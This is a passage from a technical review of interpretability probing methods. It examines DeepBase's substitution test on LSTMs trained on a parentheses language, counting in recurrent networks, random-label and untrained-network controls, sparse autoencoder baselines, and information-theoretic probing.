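and the overall score is the average of all the $S_i$. It is close to 1 if the baseline and treatment changes form two tight, well-separated clusters, and close to 0 if they are thoroughly mixed. For example, if two baseline perturbations change a unit by 0.0 and 0.2, and two treatment perturbations change it by 1.0 and 1.2, the score is about 0.80. Finally, the researcher computes the same score for an equal number of randomly chosen units, because any two sets of replacements may produce some separation in any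 unit.

The score doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, because multiplying every activation by ten multiplies both $p_i$ and $q_i$ by ten and doesn't change their ratio. It also doesn't depend on which set of changes is larger. The hypothesis predicts that a unit will react strongly to the treatment perturbations and hardly at all to the baseline perturbations, but a unit that did the opposite would score just as well.

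The choice of replacements matters even more. Besides not being a conjunction, "chicken" is rarer than "and", has a concrete meaning, and makes the sentence ungrammatical. A unit that responded to any of these differences could pass the test. Sellam and colleagues ran it on their translation network for determiners, coordinating conjunctions and possessive pronouns, and the selected units separated the two kinds of change better than random units did. This shows that the units respond to something that distinguishes the replacements, which a correlation on unaltered text cannot show. But "with" would be a fairer treatment perturbation for "and", since "He watched Rick with Morty" is still a normal English sentence.

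### Four units trained to give a known answer

A test of this kind is hard to evaluate on an ordinary network, because nobody knows which units really track the concept. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM with 16 hidden units and forced some of them to learn the hypothesis. Besides the usual loss for predicting the next symbol, $g_T$, they used an auxiliary loss, $g_h$, that was low when the specialised units' outputs were close to the output of $h$. The combined loss was

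$$g_M = w\,g_h + (1 - w)\,g_T.$$

By default they specialised four units and weighted the two losses equally ($w = 0.5$). DeepBase then searched the network with an L1-penalised logistic regression, kept the units that scored above 15 and ran the substitution test on them. The researchers call the specialisation only a weak form of ground truth. A loss can push four units to match a label, but some hypotheses may need only one of them. The loss also can't determine how the units come to match the label, so they can track either a digit or a count wherever the two agree.

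The first hypothesis was that the current symbol is a parenthesis. Baseline perturbations replaced one kind of parenthesis with the other, and treatment perturbations replaced an opening parenthesis with a number. The two sets of changes formed clear clusters for the units that DeepBase selected but overlapped considerably for random units. The selected units also had higher silhouette scores than random ones at every weight $w$ tested, and the results were similar when the researchers varied the number of specialised units.

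Since the hypothesis was about the symbol itself, the input confound could not mislead anyone here. But a unit that tracks the nesting level would also do well on this test. Suppose two parentheses are open after the prefix. An opening parenthesis takes the level to 3, a closing one takes it to 1, and a digit leaves it at 2. The baseline perturbation, replacing "(" with ")", therefore changes the unit by −2, and replacing "(" with a digit changes it by −1. These changes form two perfectly separate clusters, even though the unit reacts more strongly to the baseline perturbation, which should not affect a parenthesis detector. If half of the baseline perturbations instead replace ")" with "(", those change the unit by +2. With equal numbers of baseline and treatment perturbations and no noise, the unit's silhouette score would still be about 0.46. The researchers had trained the units to detect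 parentheses, so parenthesis detection remains the likely explanation for their result. Anyone applying the test to an unknown unit would also need to look at the size and direction of the changes.

### Why the nesting level did not stand out

The second hypothesis returned the current nesting level. Its selected units did no better than random ones, which Sellam and colleagues put down to its closeness to the network's own task. The rules of the language show how close the two are, because they determine which symbols can come next:

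- at level 0, the digit 0 or an opening parenthesis;
- at levels 1, 2 and 3, the digit for that level or either parenthesis;
- at level 4, the digit 4 or a closing parenthesis.

At level 0 the string may also end. Each level allows exactly one digit, so a network that predicts the next symbol correctly must make a different prediction at each level.

This is an objective confound in an extreme form, and it follows that a linear probe for the level exists inside any network that has learned the language well. As in a transformer, the output layer gives each symbol a score that is a weighted sum of the activations. If the network has learned which digits are legal, then at level 2 the digit 2 gets a higher score than the other four digits. Comparing the five digit scores and taking the highest therefore recovers the level at every position, and the network needed these five scores anyway to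 predict digits. (In one variant of the language, which includes the string 0(1()1(2()))0(), a digit precedes every opening parenthesis. There, only "(" can follow a digit below 4, so the forecast reveals the level only after parentheses and 4s.)

Training on the next symbol affects all 16 units, specialised or not. If many of them help predict it, randomly chosen units will also respond to changes of level, and the specialised units will do no better than random ones. Comparison with random units can show that some units stand out from the rest, but not whether the network as a whole tracks the level. In this case, the false positive would be the claim that DeepBase had found the units responsible for nesting, though the network could still represent nesting somewhere.

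The null result doesn't prove that this happened, since the result would be the same if no unit tracked the level. The test is also hard to apply to this hypothesis. After a prefix at level 2, the legal symbols are "2", "(" and ")", which the formula for $d_t$ assigns to levels 2, 3 and 1. Replacing one of them with another always changes the level, so there is no legal baseline perturbation. One exists only if the closing parenthesis counts as part of the pair it closes, because "2" and ")" then have the same label.

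### When the level is 4

The third hypothesis was that the current nesting level is 4. Sellam and colleagues saw in advance that the specialised units might learn either the level or the digit. Their baseline perturbations replaced a 4 with another number, and their treatment perturbations replaced it with an opening parenthesis. The two kinds of perturbation produced indistinguishable changes in activation. They concluded that the units had learned to recognise the input 4 and not the nesting level.

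How far the result supports this conclusion depends on how different units would respond. Suppose the prefix is "((((" and the next symbol is 4. The baseline perturbation replaces the 4 with a 2, and the treatment perturbation replaces it with a fifth opening parenthesis.

| What the unit does | Activation at the 4 | Change when 2 replaces 4 (baseline) | Change when ( replaces 4 (treatment) | Do the changes separate? |
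|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the digit 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Tracks the level by counting parentheses | 4 | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Has nothing to do with digits or levels | Any value | Small and random | Small and random | No |

The digit detector and the unrelated unit both produce a null result. The digit detector changes a great deal under both perturbations and the unrelated unit hardly changes under either, but the silhouette score doesn't depend on scale, so it can't distinguish them. Comparing the average size of each unit's changes with its usual range would tell them apart.

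Sellam and colleagues' explanation, that the units detect the digit, is more plausible than the null result alone would make it. The auxiliary loss penalised the specialised units for departing from the label, and a unit that recognises the digit matches that label at nearly every character. An unrelated unit would have kept a high auxiliary loss and should not have scored well in the search.

A unit that follows the nesting level could also have failed this test, because both replacements break the rules of the language. In training, the network never encountered a 2 at the fourth level or a fifth open parenthesis. The auxiliary loss trained the units to distinguish level four from lower levels, but not from level five. A unit that had learned "at least four parentheses are open" would stay on in both cases, giving changes of 0 and 0. Another unit might count parentheses but correct its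 count whenever it reads a digit. Its count would drop to 2 under the baseline perturbation and rise to 5 under the treatment perturbation, so the two changes would differ, but the larger one would be in the baseline.

A positive result also would not have shown that a unit tracks nesting level. The baseline perturbation replaced a digit with another digit, while the treatment perturbation replaced a digit with a parenthesis. A unit that detects parentheses but not their depth would have changed by 0 under the baseline and +1 under the treatment, the same as the level tracker in the table.

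The illegal strings also make the labels questionable. In "((((2", four parentheses are open but the digit indicates level two. The baseline perturbation leaves the label unchanged only if parentheses alone define the level. That definition is sensible for a human reader, but in the training strings the level defined by parentheses always matched the one indicated by the latest digit. Testing the network on a string where the two conflict shows how it handles the conflict, which may reveal little about how it behaves on legal text.

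Choosing better replacements at the same position would not have helped. The test requires two legal replacements, but the only legal symbols at the fourth level are "4" and ")", so a researcher who starts from a 4 has only one.

### The same parenthesis at different depths

Researchers can use parentheses to test whether a unit tracks the nesting level or only recognises the current symbol, because parentheses are the only symbols that the language allows at several levels. They can keep an opening parenthesis as the current symbol and change the earlier input so that the parenthesis begins level 1, 2, 3 or 4. A unit that only recognises the current symbol must respond in the same way in all four cases.

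A longer run of parentheses in the earlier text would change the position in the string as well as the nesting level, and a nearby digit would reveal the answer. Strings that differ in only one early character avoid both problems. The three beginnings below are all legal and eight characters long. They differ only in the fourth character, so they end with the same four symbols.

| Beginning of the string | Level at the last ( | Detects the digit 4 | Detects ( | Counts characters | Tracks the level | Detects level 4 |
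|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
|()(()( | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
|(1(()( | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
|(((()( | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The five columns on the right show the activation expected from each kind of unit at the last character. Units that detect a digit, detect a parenthesis or count characters give the same response to all three strings, as does any unit that depends only on the last four symbols. The activation of a unit that tracks the nesting level rises from 2 to 4. The two accounts of the specialised units therefore lead to opposite predictions, and all three strings could have appeared in training.

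A unit might still differ between the strings only because it retained information about the fourth character. A baseline perturbation can check for this by changing early characters without changing the final level. For example, replacing the first "()" with "00" preserves the length and all later levels. Repeating the comparison with the crucial change in different places would also help, because a unit that tracks only one position wouldn't follow the level in every version. Like the DeepBase test, this approach compares changes that should matter with changes that should not, but it changes earlier symbols instead of the current one. The approach requires digits to be optional. If a digit had to precede every opening parenthesis, the network could obtain the new level by adding one to the digit it had just read.

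No choice of legal strings can show whether a unit detects the nesting level or helps predict the next symbol. At level 4 the network should predict a 4 or a closing parenthesis, and at level 3 it should predict a 3 or either parenthesis. In this language the level and the set of legal next symbols determine each other, so a unit that helps predict a 4 will behave exactly like a detector for level 4. Separating the two explanations requires changing the language, either by leaving out the digits or by letting digits and levels vary independently, as later crossed designs do with wording and meaning in language models.

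### Counting without digits

Leaving out the digits also shows whether recurrent networks can track depth when no symbol reveals it. If they couldn't, the digit would be the only reasonable explanation for a match with the level. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained small recurrent networks only on balanced strings of parentheses. At each step the network had to output the set of symbols that could come next. An opening parenthesis is always possible because the language has no depth limit, and a closing one is possible whenever at least one parenthesis is open. The correct output is therefore different at level 0 but the same at every level above it.

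A network that always gives the correct output must still have different internal states at different nesting levels. Suppose its state were the same after "(" and after "((". After reading a closing parenthesis, it would again be in the same state in both cases, so it would give the same output. But a second closing parenthesis is legal only in the second case, so the network would be wrong in one of them. The same argument works for any two levels, given enough closing parentheses. With a limit of four levels, a perfect network needs at least five distinguishable states.

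The training set contained 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, and a string counted as correct only if the network made no mistakes in it. With three hidden units, LSTMs got every test string of similar length right in all ten training runs. On 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, they were perfect in nine runs and made one error in the tenth. Simple recurrent networks, which lack the gates of an LSTM, had a median accuracy of about 42% on the shorter test strings and 7% on the longer ones. Suzgun and colleagues also found that an LSTM with a single hidden unit could learn the language, and its plotted activity rose at each opening parenthesis and fell at each closing one.

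Success on strings longer than any in training is good evidence of counting, because the network could not have memorised them. Neither confound easily explains this success. The current symbol has only two values, too few to identify the level, and the desired output doesn't distinguish the levels above zero. In a harder task, with six kinds of brackets whose depths varied separately, six of the eight cells in a plotted network closely followed the six depths. In other cases, some cells counted the length of the string instead, which is a good reason to keep length constant when testing for depth.

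What these networks learned was more limited than the word "nesting" might suggest. When two kinds of brackets had to close in the correct order, so that "([])" was legal but "([)]" was not, the best LSTM got only 48% of the shorter strings right and 1.5% of the longer ones. A count isn't sufficient for this language, because the network must also remember which bracket it opened most recently. Hewitt and colleagues show that the limit on depth makes a large difference here. With $k$ kinds of brackets and at most $m$ open at once, there are $k^m$ possible sequences of $m$ open brackets. A network with $d$ hidden units that store $p$ bits each can distinguish at most $2^{dp}$ states, so it needs

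$$d \ge \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}.$$

They also prove that LSTMs can handle such languages with a number of units proportional to $m \log k$. In a preliminary experiment, trained LSTMs generalized well to new strings. So the failure that Suzgun and colleagues observed, with four hidden units and no fixed limit on depth, doesn't mean that LSTMs in general can only count.

Similar counters appear in larger networks trained on the structure of real text. In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) took *Wall Street Journal* sentences whose grammatical structure linguists had marked with nested brackets. They removed all words and labels, so that "a nonexecutive director" became "(()()())", and trained a one-layer LSTM with 100 cells to predict the next symbol. The best cell's correlation with nesting depth was 0.9969. It was 0.9978 when they kept the words with the brackets,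 and 0.9995 for programs in Lisp, a programming language that uses parentheses heavily.

These are the highest of many correlations, and both depth and memory cells change slowly, so a modest correlation would mean little. But a cell that follows the depth almost exactly through whole sentences is stronger evidence. The current symbol can't explain it, because two symbols could supply only two values. Shibata and colleagues also traced how the counting works. After training, most values of the forget gate $f_t$ were close to 0 or 1, and the amount a cell added at each step was mostly close to −1, 0 or 1. In the best cell, each parenthesis moved the content by about one step, and the content ended near −2 for every sentence they plotted. That makes the end of a sentence easy to predict, since it comes exactly when all parentheses have closed.

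Individual cells tracked depth less well when the brackets carried labels, such as NP for a noun phrase or VP for a verb phrase, and none completely followed the depth of one kind of phrase. A weighted sum of cells did much better, with correlations for verb phrases of 0.983 when the input left out the words and 0.995 when it included them. Searching only single cells would therefore have underestimated how well the network tracked depth. The correlations were lower, though still positive, for networks trained on ordinary text without brackets.

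Recurrent networks can therefore learn the nesting level, and if DeepBase's specialised units detect digits instead, the reason isn't a general inability to count. Digits give a network a shortcut that the digit-free languages lack, because it can discard its previous count at each digit and then track only the parentheses that follow. In the variant where a digit precedes every opening parenthesis, it needs to count only through runs of closing ones. Counting was even less necessary for four units that received a separate reward for matching "level is 4", because recognising one symbol was enough to get nearly all of that reward.

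## 2018 to 2019: untrained networks and random labels as controls for word identity

A word's identity predicts its part of speech almost as reliably as the digits in the artificial language predicted the nesting level. "The" is nearly always a determiner, "equipment" is always a noun, and even a word with several uses, such as "run", has a most common one. In *Wall Street Journal* text that linguists have labelled with 45 part-of-speech tags, assigning each word its most frequent tag is correct for 89.9% of the words.

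A probe can do the same by identifying the word from the activations and then supplying the tag that usually accompanied that word in its training data. The other tenth of the words depend on context, but the probe may be able to memorise their tags too. If the activations also reveal the preceding word, it can learn separately that "run" is a noun after "the" and a verb after "they". A probe could therefore score well above 90% on a network that merely keeps a record of recent words, with all the grammar coming from the labels used to fit the probe.

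Researchers developed two controls for word identity. One replaces the trained network with an untrained one, whose outputs still carry information about the input words although it has learned nothing about them. The other keeps the trained network but replaces the tags with a random label for each word, which a probe can predict only by recognising the word or by luck.

### Untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared LSTMs trained on four tasks: language modelling, translation from English into German, predicting a neighbouring sentence, and reproducing the input. Most of these networks read each sentence in both directions, so the activations at a word could reflect both earlier and later words. The baseline was an LSTM with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It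 predicted part-of-speech tags and supertags, a much finer set of 1,327 labels that specify how a word combines with the words around it.

They fitted each probe on all the labelled sentences, then on 10% and 1% of them. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the first LSTM layer of the untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences:

| Target | Labelled data | Word's usual label | Untrained network | Language model |
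|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network comes within three points of the language model on parts of speech and beats the lookup rule by nearly four. Random weights contain no grammar, so the probe must have achieved that gain by learning how neighbouring words predict the part of speech. With 1% of the data, roughly 400 sentences, the untrained network falls below the lookup rule, while the language model loses less than two points. The probe can memorise only the words and combinations in its training data, and 400 sentences don't contain many.

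To test this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict a neighbouring word instead of a tag. For example, a probe might use the activations at "NLP" in "I love NLP" to predict "I", the word two places earlier. The candidates were the roughly 1,000 words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times. Probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any of the trained ones. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained networks' tagging scores come from real syntactic information.

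The result shows that the language model's advantage does not come from keeping a better record of words. But the word embeddings suggest that a good deal of its 96.7% accuracy still depends on recognising words. With 1% of the data, a probe on the language model's embeddings alone, which contain no context, scored 89.7%, against 79.1% for random embeddings. Training had presumably placed words with similar uses close together, so the probe could tag words it had not seen. The first LSTM layer added only about five points. The current token was still enough to predict most of the tags, so a probe can beat an untrained network by a wide margin and still have an input confound.

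An untrained network is also a flawed baseline, because it preserves words so well that it can beat a trained one. When the probe received all the labelled data, the untrained network reached 93.7% on parts of speech, while a network trained to reproduce 63 million sentences reached 91.8%. With 1% of the labelled data, the trained network led by 80.1% to 74.5%. Because the difference depends heavily on how much labelled data the probe receives, subtracting one score from the other at a single data size doesn't measure what training added.

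Sellam and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they used DeepBase to compare an English–German translation model with an untrained model of the same architecture. They fitted linear probes to all 1,000 units of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. The probes detected full stops well in both models. They detected phrase structure well only in the trained model, such as whether a word belongs to a noun phrase or a verb phrase, and did far better there on many part-of-speech tags, including those for numbers, adverbs and past-tense verbs. A full stop is a single token, so a probe can detect it in any network that preserves information about its input. The untrained model may have done so much worse on the other features partly because a linear probe has less capacity to memorise than Zhang and Bowman's probe, which had 1,000 hidden units. Only the trained model had single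 units that correlated strongly with any of the features.

### Random labels for every word

The second control measures memorisation directly. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) give the probe an additional task unrelated to language. For each distinct word $v$ in the vocabulary, they draw a label $C(v)$ at random from the 45 tags and assign it to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. They draw common tags more often, so that each tag is about as frequent among the random labels as among the real ones. Because $C(v)$ does not depend on the word's spelling, meaning or grammar, the probe has to identify the word and recall its label. On words that were missing from its training data, it can only be right by chance.

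Selectivity compares the two tasks:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}.$$

A toy test set of eight words shows how it behaves. The sentences are "the dogs run" and "a run tires the dogs", with the tags D (determiner), N (noun) and V (verb):

| | the | dogs | run | a | run | tires | the | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | D | N | V | D | N | V | D | N |
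| Random label | V | D | N | N | N | V | V | D |

One probe identifies each word and outputs its most common label. If "run" was mostly a verb in the training data, this probe gets seven of the eight real tags (87.5%) and all eight random labels, so its selectivity is −12.5 points. Another probe detects the part of speech in context but doesn't distinguish one noun from another. It gets all eight real tags, but it can give only one random label per part of speech. Its best choice is V for determiners, D for nouns, and either N or V for verbs, which is right for five words (62.5%), so its selectivity is 37.5 points. With a realistic vocabulary, the second probe would do far worse on the random labels, because knowing that a word is a noun hardly narrows down which noun it is.

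Hewitt and Liang applied the method to ELMo, a language model from 2018 whose two LSTM layers read each sentence in both directions. On the first layer, a simple probe and a complex one were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
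| Linear, compressed to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. The gain in tagging may therefore come from the probe itself. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten barely lowered accuracy, so the usual probes were much larger than the task required. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain it, didn't reliably improve selectivity. For a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

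The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators treat it as part of a singular name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this probe detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined them itself, which the linear probe was less able to do.

The choice of probe was less clear on a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. The random rule for this task made every occurrence of a word point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. The simpler bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words through a single matrix of weights, got 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives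 16.7, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout.) Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the most accurate one had two hidden layers. They conclude that some information about sentence structure may not be available to a bilinear probe, and that a researcher might sometimes accept lower selectivity to find it.

### Which layer knows more about parts of speech

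Several earlier studies had found that probes for part of speech did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word embeddings. Accuracy on the random labels follows from the published accuracy and selectivity:

| Activations | Linear: real / random | Selectivity | Hidden layer: real / random | Selectivity |
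|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 / 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 / 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 / 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 / 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes on the second layer are about as accurate as probes on an untrained network, though the more complex probe is slightly less accurate there than on the untrained network. This doesn't necessarily mean that the second layer contains nothing about parts of speech beyond what the words supply, because words are also hardest to recognise from that layer. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from word identity, while probes on the second have to rely more on information derived from context.

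This explanation is plausible, but selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's score on the real task comes from memorising words. A linear probe on the second layer still gets 65.2% of the random labels right, so it can recognise many words, but the figures don't show for which words it uses this ability when it predicts real tags. The paper also claims that the second layer was more selective with every probe on both tasks, but for grammatical links the bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

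### What random labels cannot detect

Control tasks can show that a probe recognises individual words and learns an arbitrary label for each, but not that it relies on a systematic connection between the words and their labels. If a network's activations recorded only each word's usual part-of-speech tag, a linear probe would get about 90% of the real tags right. It would do badly on the random labels, because all words with the same usual tag would have identical activations. Its selectivity could easily exceed every value in Hewitt and Liang's tables, even though the network ignores context.

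The artificial language of digits and parentheses has so few symbols that a linear probe can get every random label right. A probe for nesting level could then never have selectivity above zero, even if the network counted parentheses perfectly. Random labels are informative only when the vocabulary is too large for the probe to memorise easily.

Neither control detects an objective confound, because a probe that reads only the network's next-token prediction can do well against both. An untrained network has not learned to predict the next token, so the probe will do better on a trained one. Words with the same tag tend to have similar continuations, so the prediction helps the probe identify real tags, but it is unrelated to random labels.

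Researchers also disagree about what a high score on random labels measures. Hewitt and Liang attribute it to the probe, since no network could have learned the labels in advance. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which prompts a language model instead of attaching a classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By the usual measure, that made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the reverse. The labels are random, but the activations contain the word identities that determine them, so the score depends partly on the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a more basic objection. It argues that fixing one label per word turns the control into a trivial memory exercise unlike real language.

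Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes, and treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target. High selectivity is reasonable evidence that the probe hasn't just memorised the labels. But the usual-tag network would also pass this test, because its activations encode the label even though they don't encode the intended concept, part of speech in context.

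One remedy is to shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when inserted into another run. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels, so a probe that detects only position scores no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

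The paper measures success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent control for parts of speech would be to shuffle each word's real tags among its occurrences. "Run" would still be tagged mostly as a verb, so a probe could beat the control only by using information from context.

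### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

Since 2023 many researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer through a much larger hidden layer. Only a few of the hidden layer's units, called latents, are active at a time. A language model then reads text passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common.

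Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the untrained-network test for this method. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To score a description of a latent, they showed another language model the description and a text with some tokens marked, and asked whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. For the larger models, descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models.

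A further control explains much of this. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. Tokens with consistent embeddings were thus enough for high scores, even if random weights did everything else. To find out what the latents responded to, the researchers measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, using the entropy

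$$-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $v$. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models entropy rose with depth. In the random ones it stayed low, so their latents mostly detected one or a few tokens. A description such as "responds to the word *because*" can be perfectly correct for such a latent without showing that the network has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, only that average description scores fail to show it.

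Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Their baselines fixed the directions that the latents stand for, or the patterns that activate them, at random values, or let the directions move only a little from a random start. The baselines scored 0.87 on the description test, against 0.90 for full autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single latents match concepts such as sentiment. Good results from the baseline that allows some movement don't prove that arbitrary directions would do as well, because its directions can still move towards real features. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can meet this condition and still reach a similarity of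 $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with the feature.

### How well each layer reveals the token

Selectivity shows only indirectly how easily a probe can recognise words. Researchers can also measure this by training a probe to predict the token itself. Feucht and colleagues had found that such probes did steadily worse with depth in Llama-2-7b. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a more complicated pattern in newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the token's input embedding and checked which embedding in the vocabulary was closest to the result. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, rose somewhat in later layers, and fell again near the output. An input confound may therefore return in layers well past the middle.

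A linear probe for single tokens can fail on activations that still group sentences by their vocabulary, so wording may still matter where this curve is low. Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's activations were closer to those of a paraphrase than to those of a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. In the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the middle layers, where the token was hardest to recover, did especially badly on this test.

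The same limit applies when the token probe serves as a control. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) probed for abstract patterns such as ABBA, which "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share. They fitted the probe on sequences from one set of words and tested it on sequences from another set with no words in common. They also fitted a second probe of the same form to identify the visible token. The pattern probe transferred best in the model's middle layers, where the token probe did worse. They interpret this as a shift from words to relations.

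The transfer is the stronger evidence, because a probe that had learned particular words would fail on a new vocabulary. The token probe is weaker evidence than it appears, because both probes received only what each layer added to the running sum of activations. A layer may add little information about the token while the sum still contains that information from the embedding and earlier layers. The experiment measured what the middle layers add and did not test what a probe could read from their full activations.

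A more direct control is to compare the probe with the best classifier that can be built from surface features of the text. Braun requires this in addition to random labels in his test of whether a model was trained on particular questions. If the two sets of questions differ in topic or style, a probe can separate them even if the model remembers none of them, and random labels won't reveal this. For each layer, he therefore estimates how well a probe would separate sets that differ only in surface features and subtracts that estimate from the probe's result.

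On real models, subtracting the accuracy expected from surface differences alone was necessary but hard to do well. In six comparisons using Pythia models, this expected accuracy varied with depth, in one case by 29.1 points, and it varied most where the two sets differed most as text. But when Braun repeated the estimate with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation he was testing the result against. After he accounted for this, his only significant finding went from $p = 0.0075$ to $p = 0.0745$, and he withdrew the verdict. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, one of which depends on a random draw of labels, so a small difference in selectivity between two layers means little until someone has repeated the draw.

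## 2020 to 2021: how much a probe adds to what the input already tells

Testing a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise, but not how much of the answer was already in the text. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that the whole answer was already there, because a network's activations are computed from the sentence and can't contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. On this view, asking how much information a network contains about a concept tells us about language rather than the network.

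Most researchers kept probing, but because of the argument they had to explain what a probe measures, if not information. Two answers from the same period have lasted. A probe can measure how hard the property is to extract, or how much the activations add for a limited probe that already has the current word.

### Why activations contain no more than the sentence

Let $Y$ be the target, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the activations at one word. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

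$$\mathrm{H}(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

A tag that is equally likely to be noun or verb has an entropy of 1 bit, and a tag that never varies has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $\mathrm{H}(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the activations. Mutual information is the difference,

$$I(Y;R) = \mathrm{H}(Y) - \mathrm{H}(Y \mid R).$$

The data-processing inequality states that for any function $f$,

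$$I(Y; f(S)) \le I(Y; S).$$

A network's activations $R$ are a function of the input sentence $S$, so they can't contain more information about a property $Y$ than the sentence does, i.e. $I(Y;R) \le I(Y;S)$. If different sentences always produce different activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so the two quantities are equal.

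Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, because two real-valued vectors are very unlikely to be identical. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues later supported an assumption of this kind for language models, both trained and untrained. Mutual information therefore doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one, or an early layer from a late one, as long as each gives every sentence different activations.

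The same framework has a consequence for the choice of probe. A probe $q$ that outputs probabilities has an average loss of

$$\mathrm{H}_q(Y \mid R) = \mathrm{H}(Y \mid R) + \text{error of the probe},$$

where the error is never negative. Subtracting this loss from $\mathrm{H}(Y)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, which contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple.

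### What context added in eleven languages

They still wanted a baseline, and proposed control functions, which simplify the activations instead of randomising the labels. Their control functions remove context: they recover the word $W$ from $R$ and replace it with a fixed vector for that word. The gain of the activations over a control function $c$ is

$$G = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = \mathrm{H}(Y \mid c(R)) - \mathrm{H}(Y \mid R).$$

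Because $c(R)$ is a function of $R$, this equals the conditional mutual information $I(Y;R \mid c(R))$, the information $R$ adds about $Y$ once $c(R)$ is known. If the probes are perfect and each word has a different vector, it becomes $I(Y;S \mid W)$, the information the rest of the sentence adds about $Y$ once the word is known. That value would be the same for every network that represents different sentences differently.

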